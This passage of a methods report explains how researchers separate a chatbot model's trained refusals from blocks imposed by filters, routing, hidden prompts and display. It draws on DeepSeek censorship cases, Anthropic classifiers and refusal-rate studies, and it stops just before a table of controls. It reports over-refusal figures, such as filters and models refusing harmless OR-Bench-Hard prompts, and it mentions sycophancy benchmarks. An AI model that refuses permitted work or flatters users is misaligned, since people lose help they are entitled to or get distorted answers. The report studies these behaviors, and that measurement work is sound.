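# Telling a chatbot's trained behavior apart from its product's filters, hidden prompts and search

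## What stands between a model and the answer a user sees

A chatbot is a software product built around a large language model. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that turn an input into a reply. The developer surrounds the model with filters that screen questions and answers, hidden instructions, web search, and rules for switching from one model to another. Users see only the final output. Researchers often want to know how the developer trained the model to behave, and in particular whose instructions it learned to follow when the developer, the business using the model and the person typing want different things. To find this out from outside, they first have to work out which part of the product a given reply came from.

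In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported on a refusal in the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. When a user asked DeepSeek's R1 model about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the app began to type out information about the 1989 massacre, then deleted it and displayed the stock reply "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else." R1 had evidently begun an answer, and another part of the product withdrew it.

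Other tests on the same subject point to other causes. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues asked DeepSeek's web service in Chinese, "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026). The service was then running a different model, DeepSeek-V3. On all five attempts, a filter blocked the question before any answer began. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in R1, also tested V3, but through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which bypasses DeepSeek's app. V3 still refused some prompts outright, most of them about the massacre, and the likely cause of those refusals is the model's weights.

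These events can look the same on the screen. Ablove and colleagues found that DeepSeek's service gave no warning when it stopped a question at the input, so they had to read the network traffic to tell this apart from a withdrawn answer or a refusal by the model. In this report, a *model-written refusal* is one that the model generates, and a *block* is one that a filter imposes, whatever the model would have written.

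### The path of a request

A *product layer* is anything outside the model's weights that changes what the user sees. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from typed question to displayed answer into nine stages. Seven steps are enough here: input filter, routing, system prompt, memory and retrieved text, the model, output filter, and display. Their order differs somewhat between products, and some steps run more than once.

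An *input filter* is a separate classifier or rule that can stop a request before or while the model answers. It may be as crude as a list of forbidden words. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it uses smaller AI systems to detect, for example, when someone asks Claude Fable 5 to carry out a restricted biology task. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, names four policy areas that these classifiers cover and a fifth category for everything else. The four are cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, and requests that the model reproduce its internal reasoning in its reply. Harmless work can also trigger most of the four. The reasoning category can mislead researchers, because a common test method is to ask a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A researcher who does that may receive a block and mistake it for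 the model's reluctance.

*Routing* sends a user's request, unchanged, to a different model from the one the user selected. OpenAI (2025) described a router in ChatGPT that directs sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they reply. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch is temporary and happens message by message (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Consecutive replies in one chat can therefore come from different models, and the user may have to ask which one is active.

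A blocked request can also be rerouted to another model. When a classifier catches a biology request to Fable 5, another Claude model, Opus 5, answers instead. Programmers who build on Claude can switch on a similar fallback for their own applications. According to Anthropic's guide, if the classifier acts after part of the answer has reached the user, the second model continues from the partial text, so one reply can contain text from both models. For roughly an hour afterwards, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the second model, even if they are harmless.

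The next two steps add text. The *system prompt* is text that the developer or operator puts before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. The *operator* is the business or person who builds a product on a model. In a developer's own chat app, the developer is also the operator. *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of system prompts, notes that this text persists across all conversations and that companies rarely disclose it. A system prompt can tell the model to adopt a persona, avoid a subject or recommend a product, but it cannot stop or delete anything by itself.

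Memory adds saved facts about the user or passages from earlier chats to the model's input, and retrieval adds search results or documents. Outsiders cannot always turn these off. Wang and colleagues disabled memory and chat history in their tests of three chatbots, but they found no switch for web search in Google's Gemini app and had to write "do not search" into the prompt. A service can also block an answer at the search step. Ablove and colleagues observed that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's chatbot Kimi sometimes stopped after the search results arrived but before the answer began. Of the questions that passed DeepSeek's input filter, the service answered 88.3% when it skipped the search and 22.4% when it completed one. But the service chose when to search, so the gap may be due as much to the kind of question as to the retrieved text.

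The model runs only after the earlier steps have assembled its input text. Its reply depends on that text, its weights, and settings such as the amount of randomness and the length of reasoning, which the provider fixes in a chat app. Training shows directly only at this step. OpenAI, for instance, reports that it trains ChatGPT to recognize possible harmful intent from the surrounding conversation so that it can refuse or steer the user toward support. A model can also be trained to avoid a question without refusing, and a researcher who counts only refusals would miss this. *R1dacted* reports that on some prompts V3 gave a template-like reply that spoke warmly of China and did not answer the question.

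The *output filter* is a separate classifier or rule that can withhold, cut off or replace what the model wrote. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced R1, describes DeepSeek's filter. After each round of conversation, the system compares the user's question with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the question and R1's answer to another language model, V3, with a review prompt that sets out eleven safety standards, one of which requires compliance with local policies, laws and regulations. The system then retracts the exchange or leaves it standing, depending on V3's assessment. This review is a product layer because V3 and the review prompt are outside R1's weights.

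The last step is displaying the answer, and the page may not show everything the server sent. The server of Qwen, the chatbot of the Chinese company Alibaba, once sent a complete answer to "Who is the leader of China?" to the user's computer, but the browser showed an error message about inappropriate content. Baidu's chatbot also sent full answers, but the page sometimes displayed only a word or two. Display can also hide a change of model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded a switch from Fable 5 to the older Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry but not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

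### Three claims that need different evidence

The whole path can be written as a chain of functions. Let *x* be the user's message:

answer shown = D(O(M(A(R(I(x))))))

Read it from the inside out. I is the input filter, R the routing, A the assembly of system prompt, memory and retrieved text, M the model, O the output filter and D the display. Each function passes on a record of the request that grows as it goes. R adds the name of a model, A adds the hidden text, and M runs the named weights on the assembled input and adds a draft reply. If I or O blocks, it attaches a stock message and the remaining steps carry that message to the screen. (A fallback after a block is a loop: the record goes back to R, which names another model.)

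Now let *w* stand for a particular set of weights and *z* for one complete assembled input. Models choose their words partly at random, so a claim about behavior is a claim about a rate, P(X | w, z), the probability of behavior X when weights *w* receive input *z*. Three statements that sound alike in a news report then come apart:

- "The product does X" is about the whole chain, for a stated product, type of account and date.
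- "The model under this prompt does X" is about M alone, with *w* and *z* both fixed. It requires that no filter touched the reply.
- "The weights tend to do X" requires P(X | w, z) to stay high while *z* varies over a stated range, for example with no system prompt, with several different ones, and with the question in other words.

The last of these describes a *trained disposition*, which is what a model tends to do because of its weights, given a stated input and no outside filter. The definition includes the input because weights do nothing until the model receives text.

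DeepSeek's paper shows how far the first claim can stand from the other two. The company wrote 1,120 risky test questions, half in Chinese and half in English, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label each response as safe, unsafe or a rejection. R1 alone rejected 5.6% of the questions. With the filter switched on, the rejection rate was 27.3%. Suppose the filter blocks a share *b* of the questions and the model refuses a share *r* of the rest. The product's refusal rate is then

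b + (1 − b) × r

If the model refuses 5.6% of the questions that get through, *b* is about 23%. The true share could be anywhere from 21.7%, if the filter blocked none of the exchanges the model had already refused, to 27.3%, if it blocked all of them. Across that range, about four-fifths of the refusals, or more, would not have occurred without the filter. Someone who tested only the filtered service and wrote that DeepSeek had trained R1 to refuse a quarter of risky questions would have been badly wrong.

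Testing a model without its filters can also mislead about the product. In DeepSeek's test of its own system, R1 alone gave unsafe responses to 25.2% of the questions and the filtered system to 8.5%, so testing only the model would have overstated the service's rate of unsafe responses by a factor of three. DeepSeek wrote the questions itself and included only risky requests, so the figures would be poor estimates for ordinary traffic. They are still strong evidence that the filter matters, because DeepSeek could switch it on and off, which outsiders usually cannot do.

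### Why a hidden prompt is a special case

The system prompt is separate from the model's weights, but it affects answers only through them. Suppose a shop's system prompt tells its assistant never to discuss refunds, and the assistant politely refuses when a customer asks about one. The same model answers the question when the instruction is removed, so the instruction caused the refusal. But a model with different training might have discussed the refund despite the instruction. A filter would have blocked the answer from either model.

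In the notation above, let *s* be the hidden instruction and *u* the customer's question. The effect of the prompt is the difference

P(refusal | w, s and u) − P(refusal | w, u)

and this difference depends on *w*. It measures how strongly one set of weights yields to one instruction. The refusal to talk about refunds belongs to the shop's product. The readiness to obey the shop over the customer belongs to the model, and the developer trained it in, on purpose or not.

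That readiness is part of the model's *trained priority order*, the ranking it has learned among instructions from its developer, the operator and the user. *AISPA* argues that a well-aligned model can still act against users if its system prompt contains perverse incentives or puts engagement ahead of accuracy. How much damage such a prompt can do depends on how far the model will follow an operator against a user's interests. There is also evidence that models respond to a text's position as well as its content. Wang and colleagues cite *Position is Power* (Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that system prompts can alter a model's bias relative to user prompts. *Position is Power* concludes that audits have to treat the system prompt as a separate layer.

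Some developers publish how they want a model to rank instructions from different parties. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a document on intended behavior. Turley named it as the standard for ChatGPT's answers even after a switch of model. Researchers can check a model's behavior against a published rule, although the rule is a statement of intent and training may fall short of it. Where a developer publishes no full account, outsiders have to rely mostly on observing behavior. They give the model conflicting instructions from different parties and record which one it follows.

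Product layers can make a model appear to rank instructions in an order it did not learn. Suppose an operator's system prompt permits the analysis of malicious software, and a user who asks for such an analysis is refused. If a cyber classifier blocked the request, the refusal is not evidence that the model ranks its developer's rule above the operator's permission. Routing can also mislead, because the model that answers may not be the one under test and may have learned a different order of priority. In a chat app, the system prompt already contains text that the researcher can neither read nor remove, so the researcher can write only as a user, not as an operator.

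### Choosing an access route

A researcher's first practical decision is which *access route* to use to reach the system. The four routes are the developer's chat product, the developer's API (application programming interface, which lets other programs send requests to a model), another company's hosting service, and a copy of the weights on the researcher's own machines.

| Access route | What it includes | What it leaves out | Claim it can best support |
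|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Filters, routing, hidden prompt, memory, search and display, as users meet them | Control over the system prompt and most settings | What the product does |
| Developer's API | The named model, a system prompt of the researcher's choice, and any filters the developer runs there | The app's hidden prompt, memory and display; search, unless the researcher turns it on | What the model does under a stated prompt, after blocks are set aside |
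| Another company's host | The model as the host serves it, with the host's own settings and possibly its own filters | The developer's chat app; often, but not always, the developer's filters | Whether a behavior survives outside the developer's service |
| Weights run locally | The weights, plus exactly the text and settings the researcher supplies | All outside filters, routing, memory and search, unless the researcher adds them | What the weights tend to do |

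Many studies use the API and describe the results as the behavior of "the model". That description is reliable only if no filter runs inside the API, and often one does. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a safety comparison, reported that a safeguard rejected 44.8% of its test inputs, apparently before they reached OpenAI's o3-mini. Anthropic also runs classifiers inside its API. The presence of a filter can depend on the model, since Anthropic equips Fable 5 with these classifiers but not Claude Mythos 5. Switching hosts does not always remove the classifiers. Anthropic's guide also covers Claude on Google's cloud, and its rules for billing blocked requests apply on every platform.

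The same filter can have opposite effects in an app and through an API. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests in which flagged prompts to Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps went automatically to Opus 4.8, which answered them. Through the API, the same flag produced a refusal unless the evaluator had enabled a fallback. Fable 5 answered in neither case, but someone who didn't know about the rerouting might conclude that it is more permissive in the app.

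A shared model name is weak evidence that a chat product and an API use the same weights. Wang and colleagues matched each chat product to the closest API model they could find in the providers' documentation, and they list as a central limitation that outsiders can't verify which checkpoint (saved version of the weights) produced a reply. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), a study of how chatbots rate a pseudo-scientific claim, found that Grok and Gemini models gave different results through the API and the web, even when the model name was the same. Either the product layers or different weights could explain this.

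Running a model from local weights removes this doubt about filters, and DeepSeek's paper confirms that copies of its models run elsewhere lack its risk controls. However, the weights a company publishes may belong to a different model from the one in its app. The table below shows the situation for several developers. The Google row is based on the matching by Wang and colleagues, the xAI row on *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, and the rows for Chinese products on the list that Ablove and colleagues compiled.

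| Developer | Model in the chat product, with date of observation | Route besides the chat product | Open weights compared with the app's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash, in Fast and Thinking modes (March to May 2026) | API, as gemini-3-flash-preview | Different: Google's open models are the separate Gemma family |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning (November 2025) | API, under the same name | Different: xAI has released earlier generations of Grok |
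| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | DeepSeek's API; Azure | Same name: V3 is open, as is R1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen-2.5 Max (March 2025) | Local copies of other Qwen models | Different: Qwen2.5 Instruct (72B) is open, Max is not |
| Moonshot AI, ByteDance, Baidu | Kimi-1.0; Doubao; Baidu Chat Lightning Mode (March 2025) | Varies by company | No published weights carry these names |

The same matching problem applies to Meta, long the best-known American publisher of open weights. A test of its Llama models describes Meta's own assistant only if the assistant runs the same version on the day of the test. By October 2026, the Chinese entries in the table were about a year and a half old, long enough for each company to have replaced the model in its app, and the Google entry was several months old. A researcher therefore has to repeat the check at the time of testing and record the model name,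 route, account type and date with every result.

If a developer has published the weights of the model in its app, running them locally is the best way to start studying what the developer trained the model to do. If it has published only a related model, local tests give firm results, but only about that related model. The API then becomes the main way to test the app's model, with the researcher writing the system prompt and counting blocks separately from the model's own refusals.

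## Sorting and counting refusals by the traces they leave

To count blocks separately from model-written refusals, a researcher has to label each refusal with the part of the product that produced it. The evidence lies in the status fields that arrive with a response, the way the text appears on the screen, its exact wording, and its meaning. Status fields are the most reliable, so the checks should start there:

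1. Read the stop reason, error code or block reason in the response.
2. Check whether text appeared and then vanished.
3. Look for identical wording in refusals to unrelated prompts.
4. Pass the remaining replies to a *judge model*, a language model that classifies the output of another.

If one check settles a case, the later ones are unnecessary. A refusal that only the judge finds counts as model-written, by elimination.

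### Status fields and vanishing text

An API usually returns a stop reason with each reply, which records why the text ended, for example because the reply was complete or had reached a length limit. After a block, the response may contain a special stop reason, an error code instead of a reply, or a field that names the reason for the block. Researchers can read these signals without interpreting any prose. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, used these signals to separate blocks from model-written refusals in six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

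The format of a refusal differs between companies, and even between models from one company. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked several models to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues, and ran the test every two weeks in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused only in prose. GPT-5 sometimes refused in prose and sometimes returned a code 400 error with a message that began "Invalid prompt". OpenAI's API documentation did not list this error. DeepSeek's API also returned code 400, with the message "Content Exists Risk", and classed the problem as an invalid request although the requests were correctly formed.

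Code 400 is the web's general code for a faulty request. Many test scripts discard such responses as technical failures, so they would drop these blocks from the data. The messages date from the summer of 2025, and providers change them. Before a study begins, a researcher should read the current documentation. Because it may be incomplete, the researcher should then send a few prompts likely to trigger a block and save the complete responses.

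The form of DeepSeek's refusals also varied with the language of the prompt. Dai and colleagues report that the API returned an error code when they wrote in Chinese, while refusals in English could come as ordinary sentences, sometimes with an apology. The difference was not absolute, since their list of refusal phrases includes both the error message and ordinary sentences for each language. DeepSeek refused at almost the same rate in both languages, 2.5% of the pages in English and 2.7% in Chinese. On topics that Chinese censors often suppress online, the rates were 31.4% and 30.5%. A researcher who counted only refusals written as sentences might have concluded that DeepSeek was more open in Chinese.

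A block sometimes returns an empty response. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and counted a response as a block if it was empty or had a safety-related stop reason. They found 58 blocks among 3,200 responses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 had 19 each, three versions of Claude had 19 between them, and GPT-5 had one. The other ten models had none. A technical fault can also cause an empty response, so it is worth resending the prompt before labeling the response a block.

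If the status fields show nothing, a researcher can next check how the text arrives. Chat services usually display a reply piece by piece, and a model cannot delete words that have already reached the user. So when an answer disappears, as one about Tiananmen Square did in DeepSeek's app, another part of the product removed it. To catch this, a researcher has to record the whole stream of text, not just the final screen. Even if no text disappears, a filter may still have acted, because a service can hold back the entire reply until an output filter has checked it.

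An incomplete answer is different from a withdrawn one. Dai and colleagues often saw a model agree to repeat a page, stop partway through, and then explain why or ask whether to continue. The model wrote that ending itself. If a reply breaks off mid-sentence, it may have reached its length limit, which the stop reason should show.

### When repeated wording points to a filter

Some filters return a stock sentence that looks like any other reply. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, proposed a way to find these. They studied 156,486 replies from 14 models to the request "Tell me about" followed by the name of a political figure. The names covered 2,371 people, and the requests were in up to six languages. About 3.3% of the replies were refusals, which they divided into three types:

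- An *error refusal* is an error message from the app or API in place of a reply.
- A *canned refusal* is a preset message. A refusal belongs to this type if exactly the same text appears in *n* or more responses, where *n* is a threshold that the researchers set.
- A *generated refusal* is any other reply that a judge model marks as a refusal.

Noels and colleagues assume that error and canned refusals come from moderation rules outside the model, and that generated refusals come from the model's training. They found that only DeepSeek and Gemini gave error refusals, and that Gemini gave far more when its default safety filters were on. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT gave canned refusals, as did Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, though rarely. Every model gave generated refusals.

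The rule for canned refusals is based on the idea that different questions should produce different answers, so if the same sentence keeps coming back word for word, someone probably stored it in advance. This works well for long replies but badly for short refusals, because a model that declines without giving a reason has few words to choose from and may not mention the subject at all.

We can test the rule on refusals collected by Li and colleagues, who call a refusal *bare* if it gives no reason. OpenAI's GPT-4o produced 144 bare refusals, and 72% of them (about 104) were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." With any threshold up to that number, the rule would label the sentence canned and attribute it to a filter.

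The variation in the other 28% suggests that the model wrote these refusals. Some differ from the standard sentence only by the word "but". When a prompt was emotionally charged, the refusal sometimes began with a line of sympathy and ended with the usual words. A stored message would be unlikely to vary like this. OpenAI could still have inserted a stock sentence in some cases and left the model to write the others, but repetition alone does not prove a filter.

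Meta's Llama 3.1 models provide clearer evidence, because Meta has published their weights. The smaller of the two that Li and colleagues tested gave 140 bare refusals out of 183, and the larger gave 105 out of 154. Most were slight variations on a fixed sentence, such as "I can't fulfill that request." Neither model had any detected blocks. The requests went through OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to other companies' hosts, so a host's filter could have produced these refusals, but it is more likely that the models learned a refusal template in training.

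The rule also depends on the size of the study. Suppose a model uses its favorite sentence in a share *p* of its *N* refusals. The expected number of copies is

N × p

and the sentence becomes canned once that number reaches *n*. If *p* is 2%, a study with 150 refusals will find about three copies, and a study with 5,000 will find about 100. With a threshold of ten, the same model would appear to have no filter in the small study and to have one in the large study. A researcher can avoid this by setting the threshold as a share of all refusals. That does not solve the problem of short sentences, and a lower randomness setting will also produce more copies.

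The rule will also count some refusals as generated that the model under test never wrote. These include stock messages that appear fewer than *n* times and stock messages into which the service inserts the user's topic or a link. They also include refusals written by a fallback model after a filter blocks the request. Noels and colleagues list the threshold between canned and generated refusals as a source of ambiguity.

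Repeated wording is therefore a reason to look more closely. The first check is for near-copies, since small changes in wording suggest that a model wrote the text. Sending the same prompt many times also helps, because a fixed classifier should normally give the same result for the same text, while a model's replies vary. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, DeepSeek refused on some dates and answered on others for only seven pages in English and three in Chinese, compared with 173 pages for GPT-4.1. This fits the other evidence that many of DeepSeek's refusals come from a filter.

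Models, like filters, can refuse the same request every time. Dai and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 each of two pages 100 times, and it refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times and "History of abortion" all 100 times. A mix of answers and refusals within a short period suggests that the model is responsible, but perfectly consistent refusals could come from either a model or a filter.

### Classifying the remaining replies

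Searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" can give different refusal rates from using judge models. Jordan compared the two methods on the same replies. A search for typical refusal openings put the refusal rate at 32.8% for GPT-5 mini and 7.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, while judge models put it at 20.9% and 11.5%. GPT-5 mini therefore refused almost five times as often as Opus 5 by the search, but less than twice as often by the judges. GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered the question, while Opus 5 tended to decline in a conversational style that the search missed.

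Phrase lists also go out of date. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the figure had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Dai and colleagues had to write an almost entirely new list when they moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.

Studies that use a judge model define refusal differently. Jordan told the judges to count an offer to do a different task as a refusal. Noels and colleagues counted replies that only pointed to another source and, in some cases, statements that the model did not know the person. Their judge even counted a Gemini reply that distinguished between two well-known men named Michael Collins. Dai and colleagues used a narrower definition and left evasions out of their refusal rates, such as when DeepSeek was asked to repeat a passage about Taiwan and instead wrote that Taiwan was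 an "inalienable part of China". Refusal rates from two studies are comparable only if both classify replies like these the same way.

The reason a model gives for refusing is weak evidence of the cause. A model may have learned in training to mention "my guidelines", even though the phrase can suggest a filter or a hidden prompt. Li and colleagues found that about 12% of the larger Llama model's refusals cited rules or policies of this kind, with no sign of a block.

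Length is another common excuse. In the first run by Dai and colleagues, GPT-4.1 refused 166 pages, citing length for 103 of them. Over the whole study, length accounted for 69.8% of its refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. The researchers later cut long pages to 19,000 characters and tried again, but GPT-4.1 still refused some of them as too long. It refused a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, partly citing its "extraordinary length", although it had repeated longer pages more than 380 times.

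Length does not fully explain these 166 refusals, but counting them all as political moderation would also be wrong, because only 63 had no mention of length. A researcher could compare sensitive pages with neutral pages of the same length to find out how much the subject matters.

Judge models can also run into filters. Li and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as their main judge, and it failed to classify 17 of the 3,200 responses. They also tried Claude Opus 4.8 on a sample of 100, and Anthropic's service returned no usable label for five. Three of those five prompts concerned malware, one concerned toxic gas and one concerned attacks by armed drones. Human annotators had classed four of the five replies as refusals. The labels are therefore missing for the most dangerous prompts, which models also refuse most often.

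A missing label should have its own category. Counting it as an answer makes the refusal rate too low, and counting it as a refusal makes the rate too high. The failure may also be hard to notice. Jordan found that when Gemini's safety filter stopped a judgment, the API returned an empty string without any error. The script then retried with shorter extracts of the reply and recorded a blocked judgment if every attempt failed.

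It also helps to use two judges from different companies and to check a sample by hand. Jordan reports that a human labeled 100 replies, mostly hard cases. The two judges agreed with each other on 89 of these, and the human agreed with them on 81 of the 89. In seven of the eight disagreements, the judges labeled the reply a refusal and the human labeled it an answer, so judged refusal rates may be slightly too high.

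### How many refusals come from the filter

Labeling each refusal by its source can greatly change the totals. Jordan sent 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets to six models through their developers' APIs, once per prompt. Anthropic's input filter blocked 794 of the prompts to Opus 5, or 10.4%, and the model itself wrote 790 refusals. Blocks made up 50.1% of the combined total, and 517 of them were of prompts that the test sets' creators had labeled harmless.

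Jordan concludes that for about half of Opus 5's refusals, the request never reached the model. That may be slightly too strong, because the same appendix defines a block as happening before or during generation, so Opus 5 may have begun an answer in some cases. The status field shows that a filter stopped the request, but not necessarily when.

The other models had far fewer blocks. GPT-5.6 Sol had 146, compared with 1,029 refusals written by the model. The two Gemini models together had 57, and the input filters blocked nothing for GPT-5 mini or for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model. Output filters stopped only four replies in the whole test.

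One of the test sets, OR-Bench-Hard, contains 1,319 harmless prompts that look dangerous. Researchers use it to measure over-refusal, a model's tendency to refuse requests it should answer. The filter blocked 17.4% of these prompts for Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. The filter accounts for 73.7% of the combined 23.6%.

Opus 5's rank among the six models depends on whether blocks count as refusals. If only model-written refusals count, it has the lowest rate, just below Gemini 3 Flash's 7.0%. If blocks count too, it has the third-highest rate, after Haiku 4.5 (32.8%) and GPT-5 mini (25.9%), but that rate describes Anthropic's service rather than Opus 5's training.

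Separate counts can also show where a change took place. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, according to Dai and colleagues. Neither GPT-5 nor OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate classifier that programmers can use to screen text, showed a similar rise, so the change seems specific to GPT-4.1 and not the result of a stricter general classifier. However, each topic had only about ten pages, so the rise may represent no more than four pages.

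### What blocked prompts conceal

When a filter blocks a prompt, it hides what the model would have done, so the rate of model-written refusals is an incomplete measure of the model's training. The more prompts the filter blocks, the less the remaining data show. In Jordan's test of Opus 5 on HarmBench, a set of 191 harmful requests, the filter blocked 66 prompts (34.6%) and the model refused another 114 (59.7%). The two judges did not both class the other 11 replies as refusals.

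As before, *b* is the share of prompts blocked and *r* the share of the rest that the model refuses. Let *q* be the share of the blocked prompts that the model would have refused if it had received them. The model's own refusal rate, without the filter, is

(1 − b) × r + b × q

The first part is the 59.7% that Jordan observed. In the second part, *b* is 34.6% and *q* is unknown. If Opus 5 would have answered every blocked prompt, *q* is 0 and the model's own refusal rate is 59.7%. If it would have refused every one, *q* is 1 and the rate is 94.3%. The rate must fall within this range, but these data can't show where. The range is as wide as the share of blocked prompts, so a larger test set would not narrow it.

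The next table gives the same calculation for four test sets, using the percentages that Jordan reports for Opus 5.

| Test set | Blocked | Refused by the model | Refusal rate among prompts that got through | Possible rate without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful) | 34.6% | 59.7% | 91.3% | 59.7% to 94.3% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful part) | 18.6% | 71.1% | 87.3% | 71.1% to 89.7% |
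| StrongREJECT (harmful) | 16.3% | 80.8% | 96.5% | 80.8% to 97.1% |
| OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | 17.4% | 6.2% | 7.5% | 6.2% to 23.6% |

The refusal rate among the prompts that got through, 91.3% for HarmBench, may not apply to the blocked prompts, because filters are supposed to be selective. The blocked prompts may be the most blatant ones, which the model would probably refuse even more often. Or the filter may react to a subject, such as computer security, on which the model would often have helped. A developer that relies on a filter might also train the model less strictly in the areas the filter covers.

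The table gives some reason to think the filter and the model respond to different things. The filter blocked 16.3% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT and 17.4% of the requests in OR-Bench-Hard, which look harmful but aren't. Of the prompts that got through, Opus 5 refused 96.5% of those from StrongREJECT and 7.5% of those from OR-Bench-Hard, so it separated the two kinds of request far more sharply than the filter did.

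The gap matters most when someone ranks models. On HarmBench, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote refusals to 71.2% of the prompts, compared with 59.7% for Opus 5. These rates don't establish that OpenAI has trained its model to refuse harmful requests more often than Anthropic has, because they leave out how Opus 5 would have responded to the 66 prompts that were blocked. If it would have refused 22 of them, the two models would tie, and if it would have refused more, Opus 5 would rank higher.

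The reversal is likely, since Opus 5 refused more than nine in ten of the HarmBench prompts it received. If it would refuse the blocked prompts at least as often as the others, its own refusal rate is between 91.3% and 94.3%, well above 71.2%. That assumption is reasonable for a set made up entirely of harmful requests, but anyone who publishes the ranking should state it.

GPT-5.6 Sol also had blocks, and Jordan does not break them down by test set, so 71.2% is a lower limit for that model too. Each model also answered each prompt only once, and with 191 prompts, chance alone can move either rate by six or seven percentage points.

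The choice of denominator can hide the same problem. Li and colleagues give two refusal rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro on their harmful prompts. The model wrote refusals to 110 of the 200 prompts, or 55%. Another table leaves out 19 blocks and two replies that the judge could not classify, which raises the rate to 61%. Both figures are accurate, but using either to estimate how often the model would refuse without filters requires an assumption about the 21 missing cases. The 55% is correct only if the model would have answered all of them, and the 61% only if it would have refused them at the same rate as the rest. Without either assumption, the rate could be anywhere from 55% to 65.5%.

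### When the filter and the model would both refuse

Suppose a user asks for working malware, and a filter blocks the request, which the model would have refused anyway. Philosophers call such an outcome *overdetermined* because it has two causes, either of which would have been enough. The filter stopped the request, but the user would not have received the malware even without the filter.

The two statements lead to different counts. The filter imposed 73.7% of Opus 5's refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, but some of those prompts might have met a refusal from the model as well. The share of refusals that would disappear without the filter is

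b × (1 − q) ÷ (b + (1 − b) × r)

For OR-Bench-Hard, this figure could be anywhere between zero and 73.7%. If Opus 5 refused the blocked prompts at the same 7.5% rate as the other prompts, the figure would be about 68%, so most of the over-refusal would go away.

On HarmBench, by contrast, filter blocks made up about 37% of all refusals. But if Opus 5 would have refused 91.3% of the blocked prompts without the filter, removing it would eliminate only about 3% of all refusals. That smaller figure measures what the filter adds. For a study of training, the blocked prompts that the model would have refused anyway are evidence about the model that the filter hides.

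The direct solution is to observe both the filter's decision and the model's for every prompt, as DeepSeek could with R1. Outsiders can sometimes approximate this if a developer offers its classifier separately. Dai and colleagues sent each Wikipedia page to OpenAI's moderation endpoint and, in a separate request, to the GPT models. To simulate ChatGPT, they counted a page as refused if either the endpoint or the model rejected it.

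On average, the endpoint flagged 2.4% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. Together they would stop 2.4% of the pages if GPT-5 refused only pages that the endpoint also flagged, and 3.6% if they never rejected the same page. The subjects they rejected most often were largely different, which suggests a total in the upper part of that range. A researcher who records both decisions for each page can count the overlap.

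The simulation depends on the assumption that ChatGPT hides whatever the endpoint flags. Dai and colleagues took this assumption from earlier research, not from a statement by OpenAI about the current product. GPT-5's error messages also suggest that the API has its own filter, which may not flag the same content as the public endpoint.

If no separate classifier is available, a researcher can send each blocked prompt several more times. A prompt close to the filter's threshold may get through on some attempts, and the model's replies then give at least some information about *q*. These borderline prompts are probably milder than the ones the filter always blocks, so the result will not hold for all blocked prompts. Published results should list blocks, model-written refusals, other replies and missing labels separately, so that readers can calculate the range themselves.

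## Putting the same prompts to the chat product and the API

An API response usually includes status fields that help label a refusal. A chat product may show only text, so outsiders need another way to find out what the product adds. They can send the same prompts to the product and the API and compare the results prompt by prompt, which statisticians call a *paired design*. Because both receive the same prompts, neither can do worse just because its prompts were harder.

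The comparison has to allow for randomness. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability *p*, and the two routes are identical. If a researcher sends the request once by each route, the chance that one refuses and the other answers is

2 × p × (1 − p)

GPT-4.1 refused to repeat one Wikipedia page in 75 of 100 attempts. At that rate, a single run through the chat product and a single run through the API would give different results 37.5% of the time, even if the two behaved identically. The researcher therefore needs to run the prompt several times through each, to see whether they differ from each other more than each one varies on its own.

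### The controls and what they leave open

Wang and colleagues compared seven systems in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the closest API models, asking both the same questions five times each. The questions came from nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. Six of these, with 858 questions in all, cover general abilities such as mathematics, science and common sense. The other three measure social bias, factual knowledge and *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or side with them.

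The sycophancy benchmark uses posts from "Am I the Asshole?" (AITA), a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The model gets each conflict twice, once as the original poster told it and once from the other party's side. If it tells both parties they did nothing wrong, the benchmark counts it as sycophantic.

The next table lists the main controls.

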